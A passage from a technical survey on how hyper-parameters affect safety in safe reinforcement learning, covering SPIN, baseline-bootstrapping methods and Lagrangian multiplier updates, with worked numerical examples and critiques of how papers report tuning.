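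Comparing SPIN with the version that has no safety test gives a rough estimate of how good the test is. At speed 2, the version without the test ran unsafe policies 40.2% of the time, so about 40% of its candidates were unsafe. SPIN ran unsafe policies 6.4% of the time. If about the same share of its candidates were unsafe, its test must have passed roughly one in six of the unsafe ones (6.4 / 40.2). A valid test with α = 5% would pass at most one in twenty. At speed 1, the same calculation gives one in eight. SPIN's average of 4.7% at that speed is within the limit, but apparently because most candidates were safe anyway.

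This estimate is crude. The version without a test used all its data for the search, and then learned from whatever policies it had run. At speeds 2 and 3, however, the conclusion that the test passes too many unsafe candidates hardly depends on it, because a valid test would keep the rate at or below 5% even if every candidate were unsafe. (The paper's pseudocode, read literally, halves the error probability of each bound a second time, which would make the excess more surprising still.)

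There are several possible causes. Some of the basis sizes can't match the true trend. The wild bootstrap is approximate when there are few episodes. SPIN also reuses its test data, as the repeated version of high-confidence policy improvement did. Chandak and colleagues consider the resulting error negligible compared with the error from assuming the environment doesn't change. There were no violations at speed 0, which is consistent with their view, but few candidates there were unsafe.

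An average can't separate these causes, but breaking down the same trials by basis size and update interval could, and it would take no further computing time. Each of the four basis sizes accounts for about 250 of the 1,000 settings. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the sizes had a violation rate of 4% and the fourth had 14.4%. The average would be the reported 6.6%, and the practical advice would be to avoid the fourth size. If all four sizes had a rate of 6.6%, avoiding any one of them wouldn't help.

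### How bad could individual settings be?

The paper's main results give averages and standard errors, which describe how precisely the trials measured the average. They don't show directly how much the settings differ from each other. By Markov's inequality, an average of 6.6% leaves room for the following:

| Violation rate at a setting | Largest possible share of settings |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 33% |
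| 50% or more | 13.2% |
| 100% | 6.6% |

The same average would also result if all 1,000 settings had a rate of 6.6%.

Chandak and colleagues say that SPIN's violation rate is robust to changes in hyper-parameters, citing its results across different data splits and search objectives. At speed 3, the violation rates of the four versions of SPIN range from 5.4% to 7.1%, so the claim holds for those two choices. But each rate is an average over the sweep, so it can't show whether the violation rate is equally stable when the basis size changes from 5 to 2, where one would expect it to be less stable.

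The averages are more reliable as a comparison between algorithms. Both algorithms drew their shared hyper-parameters from the same ranges, so neither benefited from extra tuning. SPIN also had one more hyper-parameter that could be set badly. The authors chose the ranges, and different ranges would change the figures, but only a very lopsided choice would reverse a gap of 4.7% against 19.8%.

Reporting only the best setting could easily have hidden that gap. A very high entropy weight pushes the search towards policies that choose actions almost at random. These seldom pass the safety test, so the safe policy stays in place. A researcher who looked for the lowest violation rate among 1,000 settings would therefore probably have found zero for both algorithms.

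### The diabetes results

For diabetes treatment, Chandak and colleagues give the results only as plots. SPIN and the stationary method improved on the doctor's prescription by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its violation rate near 5% when the patient's body changed. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the stationary method sometimes found better policies than SPIN but lost that advantage because it also ran policies worse than the prescription.

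The diabetes simulator is the harder test for SPIN, because its equations are nonlinear and no basis size is known to fit the true trend. Its violation rate is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers only see the return of one simulated day, which depends partly on luck. In the recommender system, they can calculate a policy's expected return exactly.

They therefore compared the average return on each day across the trials running a new policy with the average return of the safe policy. If the new policies did worse on average, the share of trials running them counted as violations. With one trial per setting, this average appears to combine policies from different settings. Suppose 400 of 1,000 trials are running new policies on a given day, and 300 of these are much better than the safe policy while 100 are slightly worse. The average is then above the safe policy's, so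 the day counts as having no violations, although 10% of the patients are worse off. If the 100 were bad enough to pull the average below the safe policy's, the day would count as having 40% violations.

The diabetes figure is therefore not quite an average of the violation rates at individual settings, and the tail bound doesn't apply to it. Running more trials at each setting would have let the researchers judge the settings separately, but they evidently thought this would take too much computing time.

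Whatever setting the user chooses, importance sampling needs the probability with which the old policy chose each dose, and Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating these probabilities from data may raise the violation rate. They suggest that users run standard goodness-of-fit tests on the curve before relying on the forecast. Users could also choose the basis size with such a test instead of at random, provided they did so without looking at the data for the final test.

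### Reporting in later papers

Averaging over a distribution of settings doesn't seem to have become standard practice in safe reinforcement learning since 2020. Several later papers describe other approaches in their hyper-parameter sections, but that is too few papers to rule out that someone has adopted it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) studies shields, components that block an agent's dangerous actions. It uses the default settings from a code library's examples and considers tuning for every task out of scope. It also plots results for different learning rates and network sizes on two of the tasks, which shows how sensitive the agents are to each. *SaFormer* (2023), which learns safe policies from recorded data, lists a single setting for each method, including a penalty factor of 0.25 for its own. Others can use this list to repeat the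 experiment, but not to tell how the methods would compare at other values.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues report the result for every hyper-parameter value they tried, with the best safe one in bold. Readers can therefore calculate averages, which sometimes rank the algorithms differently. On the block-pushing task, three learning rates gave FOCOPS rewards of 49.8, 50.3 and 47.7, all within the cost limit. Another algorithm earned 8.5, 31.4 and 58.4, and its best result was also within the limit. That algorithm has the higher best result, but FOCOPS has the higher average, 49 to 33. Three learning rates with three seeds each are a very small sample, but the average is the more useful comparison for a user who has to guess the learning rate.

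*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closest to SPIN in subject. Its hyper-parameter table lists five as selected by validation, including the strength of the safety margin and the target violation level. Tuning the safety margin this way is ordinary, but tuning the target violation level is more troubling because it resembles α, which the user should set. If the researchers choose the target according to how well the algorithm performs, meeting it is weaker evidence that the algorithm can satisfy a requirement set in advance. A user would also need a safe source of validation data to repeat the selection.

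The computation required is one likely reason for the slow uptake. Each run in the *CRAX* sweep on block pushing took 300 million steps, so one trial at each of 1,000 settings would take 300 billion steps per algorithm. But some researchers run that many trials. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers changing environments but not safety, uses 200 trials per tuning run and then at least 1,000 seeds for its evaluation sweeps. This is a careful version of tune-and-report, because the evaluation seeds are separate from the tuning seeds. The evaluation uses at least as many seeds as SPIN's diabetes experiment used settings for each algorithm and speed, but it measures variation due to chance after tuning. A user who can't tune would learn more from the same number of runs at random settings.

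## Baseline bootstrapping: settings tuned on one problem and used on a hundred

SPIN and high-confidence policy improvement both search freely for a new policy, then use held-out data to decide whether it may replace the safe one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed an algorithm, SPIBB, that restricts the search instead of testing its result. Where there are too few records to judge an action, the new policy has to copy the safe one.

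### Copying the safe policy where records are scarce

SPIBB is designed for problems with a limited number of states and actions, such as a small grid or a patient's condition sorted into categories.

1. It counts how often each action appears in each state in the recorded data.
2. It uses the same records to estimate each action's average reward and the probability of each next state. Together these estimates form a learned model.
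3. It marks every pair of state and action with fewer than N records as uncertain. The new policy must give an uncertain action the same probability as the safe policy does.
4. It finds the policy with the highest return in the learned model under this restriction. In each state, all the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

In an invented example, a doctor gives patients with high glucose the usual dose 95% of the time and a higher dose 5% of the time. Among 200 recorded visits, the usual dose worked in 80% of 190 cases and the higher dose in 90% of 10. With N = 20, the higher dose counts as uncertain because it has only 10 records, so it keeps its 5%. The other 95% can only go to the usual dose, so the policy stays the same. With N = 5, both doses have enough records, and the new policy gives every patient the higher dose.

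If the higher dose really works in only 60% of cases, the chance that it appears to work in more than 80% is about 22% after three records, 5% after ten and 0.6% after thirty. The threshold N is therefore a safety-side hyper-parameter, and if N is too low, no later test will catch the mistake.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. They have no safety guarantee for this variant, yet it was safer than the original in most of their experiments. Both versions require the safe policy's action probabilities, which a doctor is unlikely to have written down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, proved guarantees for a version that estimates these probabilities from the records, and found that it performed almost as well.

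### The threshold in theory and in practice

The theorem behind SPIBB allows a loss. With probability at least 1 − α, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the safe policy's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / α) ) − estimated improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible size of a return, and γ is the discount factor. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage in the learned model.

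The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. The safe policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. One of the thresholds tested was 20. With that threshold and α = 5%, the first term of the formula is about 128, so the theorem only guarantees that the new policy's return will be at most about 128 lower than the safe policy's. Returns can't fall below 0, so the largest possible drop is 0.4. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million.

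Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found a similar gap on Wet Chicken, a task in which a paddler earns more for staying closer to a waterfall but has to start again after going over it. A grid search for the best performance chose N = 7. They calculated that guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 would require N = 1,832,114. (Their formula gives this figure for α = 95%; for the 5% they state, it gives about 2.07 million.) Even that guarantee is modest, because the safe policy scored 29.5 and a loss of 8 would leave 21.5, just above the 20.7 scored by paddling at random. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because, with a threshold that high, it would return the safe policy unchanged for any reasonable amount of data.

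The theorem still holds at a low threshold but becomes uninformative, whereas too few terms can make SPIN's forecast false. A user who sets N to 7 or 20 is relying on experiments, and so needs to know which thresholds and problems those experiments covered.

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) explain that the threshold became a hyper-parameter because the theoretical value was usually too large to use. Much of its size comes from the term 2^S, which allows for an action that can lead to any state. They treat such an action as a chain of two-way choices, where the first is between the first state and all the others, the second is between the second state and those that remain, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the original ones, and two-way choices are easier to bound. The chain appears only in the proof, so SPIBB stays the same.

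With this change, the required number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. But 100 states, four actions and a loss of 0.1 still require over 10 million records per pair, compared with about 100 million under the standard formula. Wienhöft and colleagues call this infeasible. In their experiments, they chose ordinary thresholds, calculated the ζ that each implied, and ran SPIBB again with the lower threshold that their formulas give for the same ζ. On the five-by-five grid, this lowered a threshold of 20 to about 11. With the tighter of their two bounds, improvement began with about half as much data, which is a useful saving, but the guarantee is equally uninformative at both thresholds.

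Later work needs less data in special cases. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relations between transition probabilities, so that records of one action also provide information about others. The bounds in *Deep SPI* (2025), derived for learned world models, guarantee an improvement only if the model's estimated errors are small enough. SPIBB itself still needs someone to specify the threshold, an approach that *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a practical alternative to the stricter theory.

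### The worst one per cent of runs

Because the theorem guarantees so little at practical thresholds, experiments are needed to measure how badly the trained policies can perform. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each one with every algorithm at every setting, and calculated each policy's return. They reported the mean return and the average over the worst 1% of runs. That second average is taken over runs that share one setting but use different datasets, so it differs from an average over the worst settings.

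If the average return of the worst 1% of runs is no lower than the safe policy's return, the violation rate must be below 1%, because at least one of those runs and all of the other 99% do at least as well as the safe policy. The reverse doesn't hold, because a few disastrous runs can pull the tail average far below the safe policy's return while the violation rate stays at 0.5%. The tail average therefore reflects the severity of violations, which the violation rate doesn't measure. It also needs many runs, because the worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run.

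The algorithm with the best mean may not do best in the worst 1% of runs. Scholl and colleagues tuned nearly every algorithm by grid search and ran each one 10,000 times. Algorithms that penalise uncertain actions had the best means, but when there was little data, algorithms that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, had the best results in the worst 1%.

The choice of statistic also affects which settings look acceptable. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a neural network and replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. The mean return beat the safe policy's at thresholds of 1 and above, but the average of the worst 10% did so only at 8 and above. On the grid, they plotted the average of the worst 10% for every combination of threshold and dataset size. The original SPIBB fell slightly below the safe policy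 only at low thresholds with ten recorded episodes. A user can learn more from such a plot than from the best threshold alone. But sensitivity may differ between applications. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used SPIBB to adjust mobile-phone antennas and found it "highly sensitive" to the threshold.

RaMDP, one of the competing algorithms, is much harder to tune. It subtracts κ / √(number of records) from the estimated reward of each action. On the grid, it did very well on average at κ = 0.003, but it behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002 or below and ignored the goal at 0.004 or above. Using grid searches, Scholl and colleagues chose κ = 0.05 for randomly generated problems and κ = 2 for Wet Chicken, more than 600 times the value for the grid. Their SPIBB thresholds for the same two problems were 10 and 7. κ probably varies more because it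 is measured in units of reward, which differ between tasks, while SPIBB's threshold is a number of records.

These comparisons also tuned the tolerated failure probability, which should have stayed fixed. Laroche and colleagues searched over it for high-confidence policy improvement and reported the best result, at 90% in their notation. Scholl and colleagues selected 100% for the corresponding value in three of the SPIBB variants through their searches. Such values can produce good policies, but they no longer express a safety requirement.

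### A budget for change

SPIBB makes an all-or-nothing decision about each action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit ε on the total change in each state. Each change in an action's probability counts toward the limit as the size of the change times the uncertainty about that action. Suppose the uncertainty is 1.0 for the higher insulin dose and 0.2 for the usual one. Moving ten percentage points from the usual dose to the higher one adds up to 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12. With ε = 0.12, the probability of the higher dose could rise from 5% to 15%, but no further.

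Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that this method was provably safe if the uncertainty about the next step is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample to this condition. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, each state has about half as many records as the action, so the uncertainty there is about √2, or 1.41, times as large. This violates the condition whenever γ is above 0.71, and γ is usually above 0.9.

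Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by adding a restriction on the policy, with almost no loss of performance at tuned settings. They then chose ε on Wet Chicken so that the guarantee allowed a loss of at most 8. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, barely above the safe policy's 29.5. With a million steps, that average rose to 32.1, while the best possible policy scores 43.1. The guarantee held in every run, but choosing ε to make it informative left little room to improve on the safe policy.

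### Improving without making any objective worse

A new treatment policy might raise survival while making dangerous side effects more common. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to be no worse than the safe baseline policy on each of several objectives, with probability at least 1 − α. The user weights the objectives, and the algorithm maximises their weighted sum subject to this requirement. Without the requirement, a gain of 10 on one objective can offset a loss of 3 on another.

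They compared four methods:

- The linearised method maximises the weighted sum in the learned model and ignores the separate objectives.
- The advantage-constrained method also requires that no objective gets worse in the learned model, but trusts the model even where data are scarce.
- S-OPT adds the budget ε of Nadjahi and colleagues to that requirement.
- H-OPT extends high-confidence policy improvement, with a separate test for each objective. For two objectives, each test has an error probability of α/2.

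The guarantee for S-OPT allows each objective to fall by εV / (1 − γ). The experiments used γ = 0.99, so at ε = 0.1 the permitted loss is ten times the largest possible return. As with SPIBB, the theorem guarantees almost nothing at such a setting. It also relies on a theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues whose proof Scholl and colleagues later corrected.

The simulated problems were ten-by-ten grids with a goal in one corner and a 30% chance of a pit in each cell. The two objectives were to reach the goal quickly and avoid the pits. Satija and colleagues used three choices of weights and four safe policies, ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal. They ran each of the 12 combinations on 100 random grids, with 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 recorded episodes. Each average therefore covers 1,200 results. A result counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the safe one on either objective.

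In the first design, the settings stayed the same. S-OPT ran with ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, each reported separately, and H-OPT used one estimator with Student's t-test. Satija and colleagues plot the failure rates. The linearised method failed often at every data size. The advantage-constrained method failed often with few episodes, and less often as the data grew. S-OPT and H-OPT stayed below the 10% limit at every data size, although S-OPT failed more often at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.1.

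### One tuning problem, a hundred new ones

In the second design, Satija and colleagues tuned the settings for each combination of weights and safe policy:

1. They generated one random grid.
2. On this grid, they tried eight values of ε between 0.0001 and 5 for S-OPT, and five estimators for H-OPT.
3. They discarded every setting that violated the safety requirement there.
4. From the rest, they kept the setting with the largest improvement.
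5. They applied this setting to 100 random grids.

S-OPT now improved on the safe policy more than H-OPT did with the same amount of data, and its failure rate stayed below 10%.

This is a harder test than ordinary tune-and-report, which runs the winning setting again on the same problem with new seeds. Suppose the tuning grid happens to have few pits near the route to the goal. Even ε = 5 might look safe there, however many seeds the researcher ran. The average over all eight values would also look safe, because the grid is easy. The researcher can discover that a setting is unsafe on other problems only by testing it on new grids.

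The selection rule could easily have chosen an unsafe setting, because a setting that fails on 30% of grids has a 70% chance of passing on the one used for tuning, and the rule favours bold settings over cautious ones among those that pass. The failure rate on new grids nevertheless stayed below the limit, which is encouraging.

The 1,200 results per data size are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each combination was tuned only once. Testing on 100 new grids measures the chosen setting well, but it doesn't show how a setting tuned on another grid would have performed. That would require a new tuning grid for every test grid. The overall failure rate could also obscure one bad choice among the 12 combinations, though the appendix plots each of them separately.

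The second design represents a user who can tune on one harmless problem, such as a simulated patient, before using the chosen setting on real patients. It gives no information about the seven rejected values of ε, so it is less useful to someone who has to guess ε. The new grids also came from the same generator, with the same size, pit density and rewards. Real patients may differ from a simulated one in more ways than these grids differed from each other.

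Satija and colleagues also applied the methods to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis and chose settings on a validation set of patients. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. The table shows estimated results on held-out patients when the user puts all the weight on survival.

| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
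|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Linearised | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Advantage-constrained | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| H-OPT | 66.0 | 13.4 |

The linearised policy appears to save many more patients, but it doubles the use of rare treatments, for which the estimates are least reliable. S-OPT and H-OPT meet both requirements but improve survival only slightly. When the two objectives had equal weight, all four methods met both requirements, with survival scores of about 87. These scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies aren't ready for use in hospitals. S-OPT's margin on rare treatments is smaller than the variation between the ten random splits of the data.

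### Choosing the setting inside the guarantee

Two recent methods also return to the safe policy when the data are insufficient, but they use a statistical bound to decide when to do so. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) learns a policy that may abstain, and uses the safe policy's choice wherever it does. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement from separate data, so its rule for when to abstain is a search-side hyper-parameter, unlike SPIBB's threshold. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the safe one at most 5% of the time.

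*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee that covers the choice of setting. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and a scoring model picks the best one. The method computes lower confidence bounds on the improvement for all candidate values of N at once, so the bounds account for the search over N. It picks the value with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1, the original model's behaviour, if no bound is above zero. The guarantee holds only as the sample grows large and only for a fixed list of candidates. Within those limits, the user doesn't need to tune N on a separate problem and hope that the chosen value is also safe elsewhere.

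## Lagrangian methods: when a hyper-parameter sets the balance between reward and safety

SPIBB and its relatives start from a trusted policy, but in constrained reinforcement learning there usually isn't one. The agent begins with random behaviour and has to learn to earn reward and keep its cost under the limit at the same time. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate among the algorithms that do this without a model of the environment. They weight cost against reward using a multiplier, which determines how much safety the agent gives up for reward.

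### The price of cost

Let J_R be a policy's expected return, J_C its expected total cost and d the cost limit. For a given multiplier λ, which can't be negative, the agent maximises

J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 25 and three possible policies. The last three columns of this invented example give the formula's value.

| Policy | Return | Cost | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
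|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 70 | 51 | 15 | −30 |
| Careful | 40 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Idle | 5 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 55 |

At λ = 0.2 the robot picks the fast policy, whose cost is almost three times the limit, and at λ = 2 it hardly moves. Only multipliers between about 0.44 and 1.4 lead to the careful policy. This range depends on the units of reward. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the range would become about 4.4 to 14, and the robot would pick the fast policy at a multiplier of 1.

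A fixed multiplier is therefore a hyper-parameter that affects safety, and a poorly chosen value can lead to constraint violations. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high constraint costs, while a multiplier learned during training gave the lowest violation rate.

The usual way to learn the multiplier is to raise it while the cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below:

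new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. Take the earlier limit of 25 minutes of low glucose a day, a starting multiplier of 0 and η = 0.02. If the measured costs at the first three updates are 75, 55 and 20 minutes, the multiplier changes as follows:

1. 0 + 0.02 × (75 − 25) = 1.0
2. 1.0 + 0.02 × (55 − 25) = 1.6
3. 1.6 + 0.02 × (20 − 25) = 1.5

By the third update the cost is below the limit, but the multiplier is still close to its peak. The agent stays too cautious until the multiplier has come down, and by then the cost may be climbing again. This delay makes the cost oscillate around the limit.

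As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, the multiplier is learned and not just a hyper-parameter, but the user still has to choose its starting value and learning rate, which both affect safety.

### How much harm a slow multiplier requires

The multiplier rises only when the measured cost is above the limit, and each unit of excess raises it by η. For any agent and any task, it follows that

total excess cost during training ≥ (final λ − starting λ) / η

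The excess is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit at each update, or zero if it doesn't.

Suppose that keeping patients within the limit requires a multiplier of 3. With a starting value of 0 and η = 0.01, the total excess has to reach at least 300 minutes before the multiplier reaches 3. If each update averages over 20 patient-days, that is 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of low glucose beyond what the limit allows. Starting at 2 would cut this minimum to a third, and η = 0.1 would cut it to a tenth. Starting at 3 or above would remove it, though a multiplier that is too high reduces return until the multiplier falls. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make both the required multiplier and the minimum excess ten times as large.

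The minimum follows from the update rule alone, so a better policy-learning method can't avoid it. Any violations caused by oscillation add to this minimum.

Stooke and colleagues measured the total excess in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around an arena full of hazards. With a four-legged robot called Doggo, raising the learning rate made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared. But the highest rates also reduced the return, so the safest learning rate was not the one with the best return. At a rate of 0.1, the multiplier swung between extremes from one update to the next, which left the agent little chance to learn from rewards.

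### PID-controlled updates

The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated excess. In control engineering this is integral control, and it is known to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. In this formula, the current excess is negative when the cost is below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method, with K_I as the learning rate. The table repeats the three updates with K_I = 0.02, first without a proportional term and then with K_P = 0.02. For simplicity, both cases use the same costs.

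| Measured cost | Current excess | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 55 | 30 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | −5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The proportional term doubles the first penalty, then stops adding to it as soon as the cost falls below the limit. The derivative term adds a penalty when the cost is rising, which can slow the rise before the cost reaches the limit. Neither term removes the minimum total excess. Once the cost has settled at the limit, the current excess and the recent rise are both zero, so the whole multiplier must come from the accumulated excess. The extra terms can therefore reduce only the violations caused by oscillation.

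That reduction was large in the experiments. On one Doggo task, a proportional term damped most of the oscillations for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high up to 0.1, so K_I could be off by a factor of hundreds without much harm. Across four tasks, adding the term lowered the total excess at every K_I below 0.1. Each data point averages only four runs, but the pattern was the same for a simple point robot, a car and Doggo.

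The drawback is that this method adds hyper-parameters. Besides K_P and K_D, the published version has two constants for smoothing noisy cost measurements and a delay over which it measures the rise in cost. Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand to show that this was easy. They also addressed the problem of units by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this change, training went almost the same way when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

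Other researchers had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method "even after significant tuning efforts". In a task where a car drives to a goal, PID control had a slightly lower mean cost (13.7 vs. 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 vs. 64). The paper's own method, Sauté, had a mean cost of 0.2. But a version of Sauté was very sensitive to its budget discount in *CRAX*, so this result doesn't show that Sauté is easy to tune.

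*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points to a different weakness. If the limit is tight and the first policies are very unsafe, the accumulated excess can grow so quickly that the multiplier becomes far too large. The paper replaces the running total with a weighted average that gives older values less and less weight, which adds another hyper-parameter. As written, the new formula also no longer makes the cost settle at the limit. Once the cost is steady, the weighted average equals the current excess, so the multiplier is (K_P + K_I) times that excess. If the task needs a multiplier of 1 and the two gains add up to 0.1, the cost has to stay 10 units above the limit.

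### Twenty-five fixed multipliers

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues mapped how return and cost depend on a fixed multiplier. The 2025 version used four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A point-like robot had to circle, reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained agents at 25 fixed multipliers with ten random seeds each, for a total of 1,000 runs of ten million steps each. The multipliers started at 0 and went up to 2 for circling, 7.5 for reaching a goal, 8 for pressing a button and 3 for pushing a box.

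Spoor and colleagues plotted the return and cost from the last 5% of training against the multiplier. The best fixed value is where the cost curve crosses the limit, because lower values break the constraint and higher ones reduce the return. This value varied widely between tasks. It was higher for reaching a goal than for circling, and highest for pressing a button, but it fell again for pushing a box, which they consider the hardest of the four. A user couldn't have guessed the right multiplier for one task from the other three, even though all four tasks used the same robot.

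They also found that return plotted against cost was almost a straight line, which may help explain this sensitivity. If the line were exactly straight, with each unit of cost bringing b units of return, the agent would maximise a constant plus (b − λ) × cost. It would then drive cost as high as possible if the multiplier λ were below b and as low as possible if λ were above b, so no fixed value would reliably keep it at the limit. The real curves are not that extreme, but the closer they are to a straight line, the more precisely λ must be set. Spoor and colleagues don't know whether the near-straight line comes from the way these tasks define reward and cost.

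The ordinary automatic update, with a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035, matched the best fixed multiplier on the circling and goal-reaching tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. This makes it useful for anyone who can't search through 25 values. The comparison is limited because training on the pushing task hadn't fully converged and the automatic update ran at only one learning rate. The study also didn't use Stooke and colleagues' rescaling, which might have brought the best multipliers closer together.

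Agents trained with the automatic update reached a higher return, but they broke the constraint while learning to earn reward and only then corrected their behavior. Agents with the best fixed multiplier learned more cautiously throughout. The automatic update is the better choice in a simulator, where only the final policy matters. If an agent learns on a patient, violations during training matter a great deal too.

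Spoor and colleagues then compared the ordinary update with PID control in longer runs with six seeds. The table shows the best return achieved while the cost was within the limit, and the share of time the cost was above the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Return, ordinary | Return, PID | Time above limit, ordinary | Time above limit, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
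| Goal | 18.76 | never within limit | 47.3% | never within limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

They describe the returns as not substantially different, but the gap is about a fifth on both the button and push tasks, in opposite directions. With six seeds, this could be noise. They conclude that PID control isn't a plug-and-play solution.

This conclusion rests on a single choice of gains, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. In their main experiments, Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1, which are at least 250 times larger even after adjusting for their dividing costs by ten. A K_I of 0.0001 also makes the multiplier change very slowly. Reaching 3 would take a total excess of at least 30,000, such as 30 units in each of 1,000 updates. By the same formula, a learning rate of 0.035 would take only about 86. This could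 be why PID control never met the limit on the goal task, though it did on the button task, where the best fixed multiplier was higher. The experiment is good evidence that PID control can fail with badly chosen gains, but it doesn't show how PID control performs with reasonable ones.

### Learning the settings during the run

If the multiplier can adjust itself, perhaps the hyper-parameters that control it can too. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, proposed an algorithm that learns two of them. (They also cite earlier work by Calian and colleagues that learns the multiplier's learning rate.) Meta SAC-Lag repeats this cycle:

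1. It updates the multiplier and then the policy, using the current values of the two hyper-parameters.
2. On a fresh sample of past experience, it calculates how a small change in the safety threshold would have changed the updated policy's results, and adjusts the threshold accordingly.
3. It does the same for the entropy weight, with an objective that takes both reward and safety into account.

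Learning the entropy weight is reasonable, because users have no particular view on what it should be. The user should set the safety threshold, however, just as they set the cost limit, because it caps a discounted probability that the agent will fail. An algorithm that adjusts its own threshold may well find a better policy, but it no longer guarantees anything the user asked for. The threshold also starts at 1, which at first allows any probability of failure.

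Honari and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated robot tasks, such as rotating an egg without dropping or crushing it. They counted the training episodes that ended in failure, so the results don't depend on which threshold each algorithm used.

| Task | Fixed threshold | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 42% | 49% |
| Closing a drawer | 69% | 20% |
| Driving in a circle | 10% | 31% |
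| Moving a box without toppling it | 66% | 0.4% |
| Rotating an egg | 21% | 11% |

Meta SAC-Lag had an average failure rate of 22% across the tasks, compared with 42% for the same kind of algorithm with a fixed threshold and 41% and 44% for two other methods. But when driving in a circle, Meta SAC-Lag failed three times as often as the fixed-threshold version.

The method also still needs a starting multiplier, which was 10 on two of the tasks, 100 on two others and 1,000 on the box task. Honari and colleagues took these values from the fixed-threshold algorithm, which they had tuned for each task, so they had already done some of the tuning that the method is meant to make unnecessary. Testing how well it would work for a new user would require running it with starting multipliers drawn from a range such as 1 to 1,000.

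Newer methods continue to modify the update. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the violations of both ordinary and PID methods to sensitivity to hyper-parameters and the multiplier's delayed response. They replace PID with ADRC, another technique from control engineering, which includes both older methods as special cases. They report up to 74% fewer violations, but that is the largest reduction they found, so a typical user should expect a smaller one.

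Giving each state its own multiplier may make tuning harder. A single multiplier limits the average cost, so a policy can offset danger in one state with caution in another. To limit the cost from every state separately, recent algorithms train a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this amplifies oscillations, because adjusting the multiplier for one state also changes it for others.

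### What the benchmarks leave open

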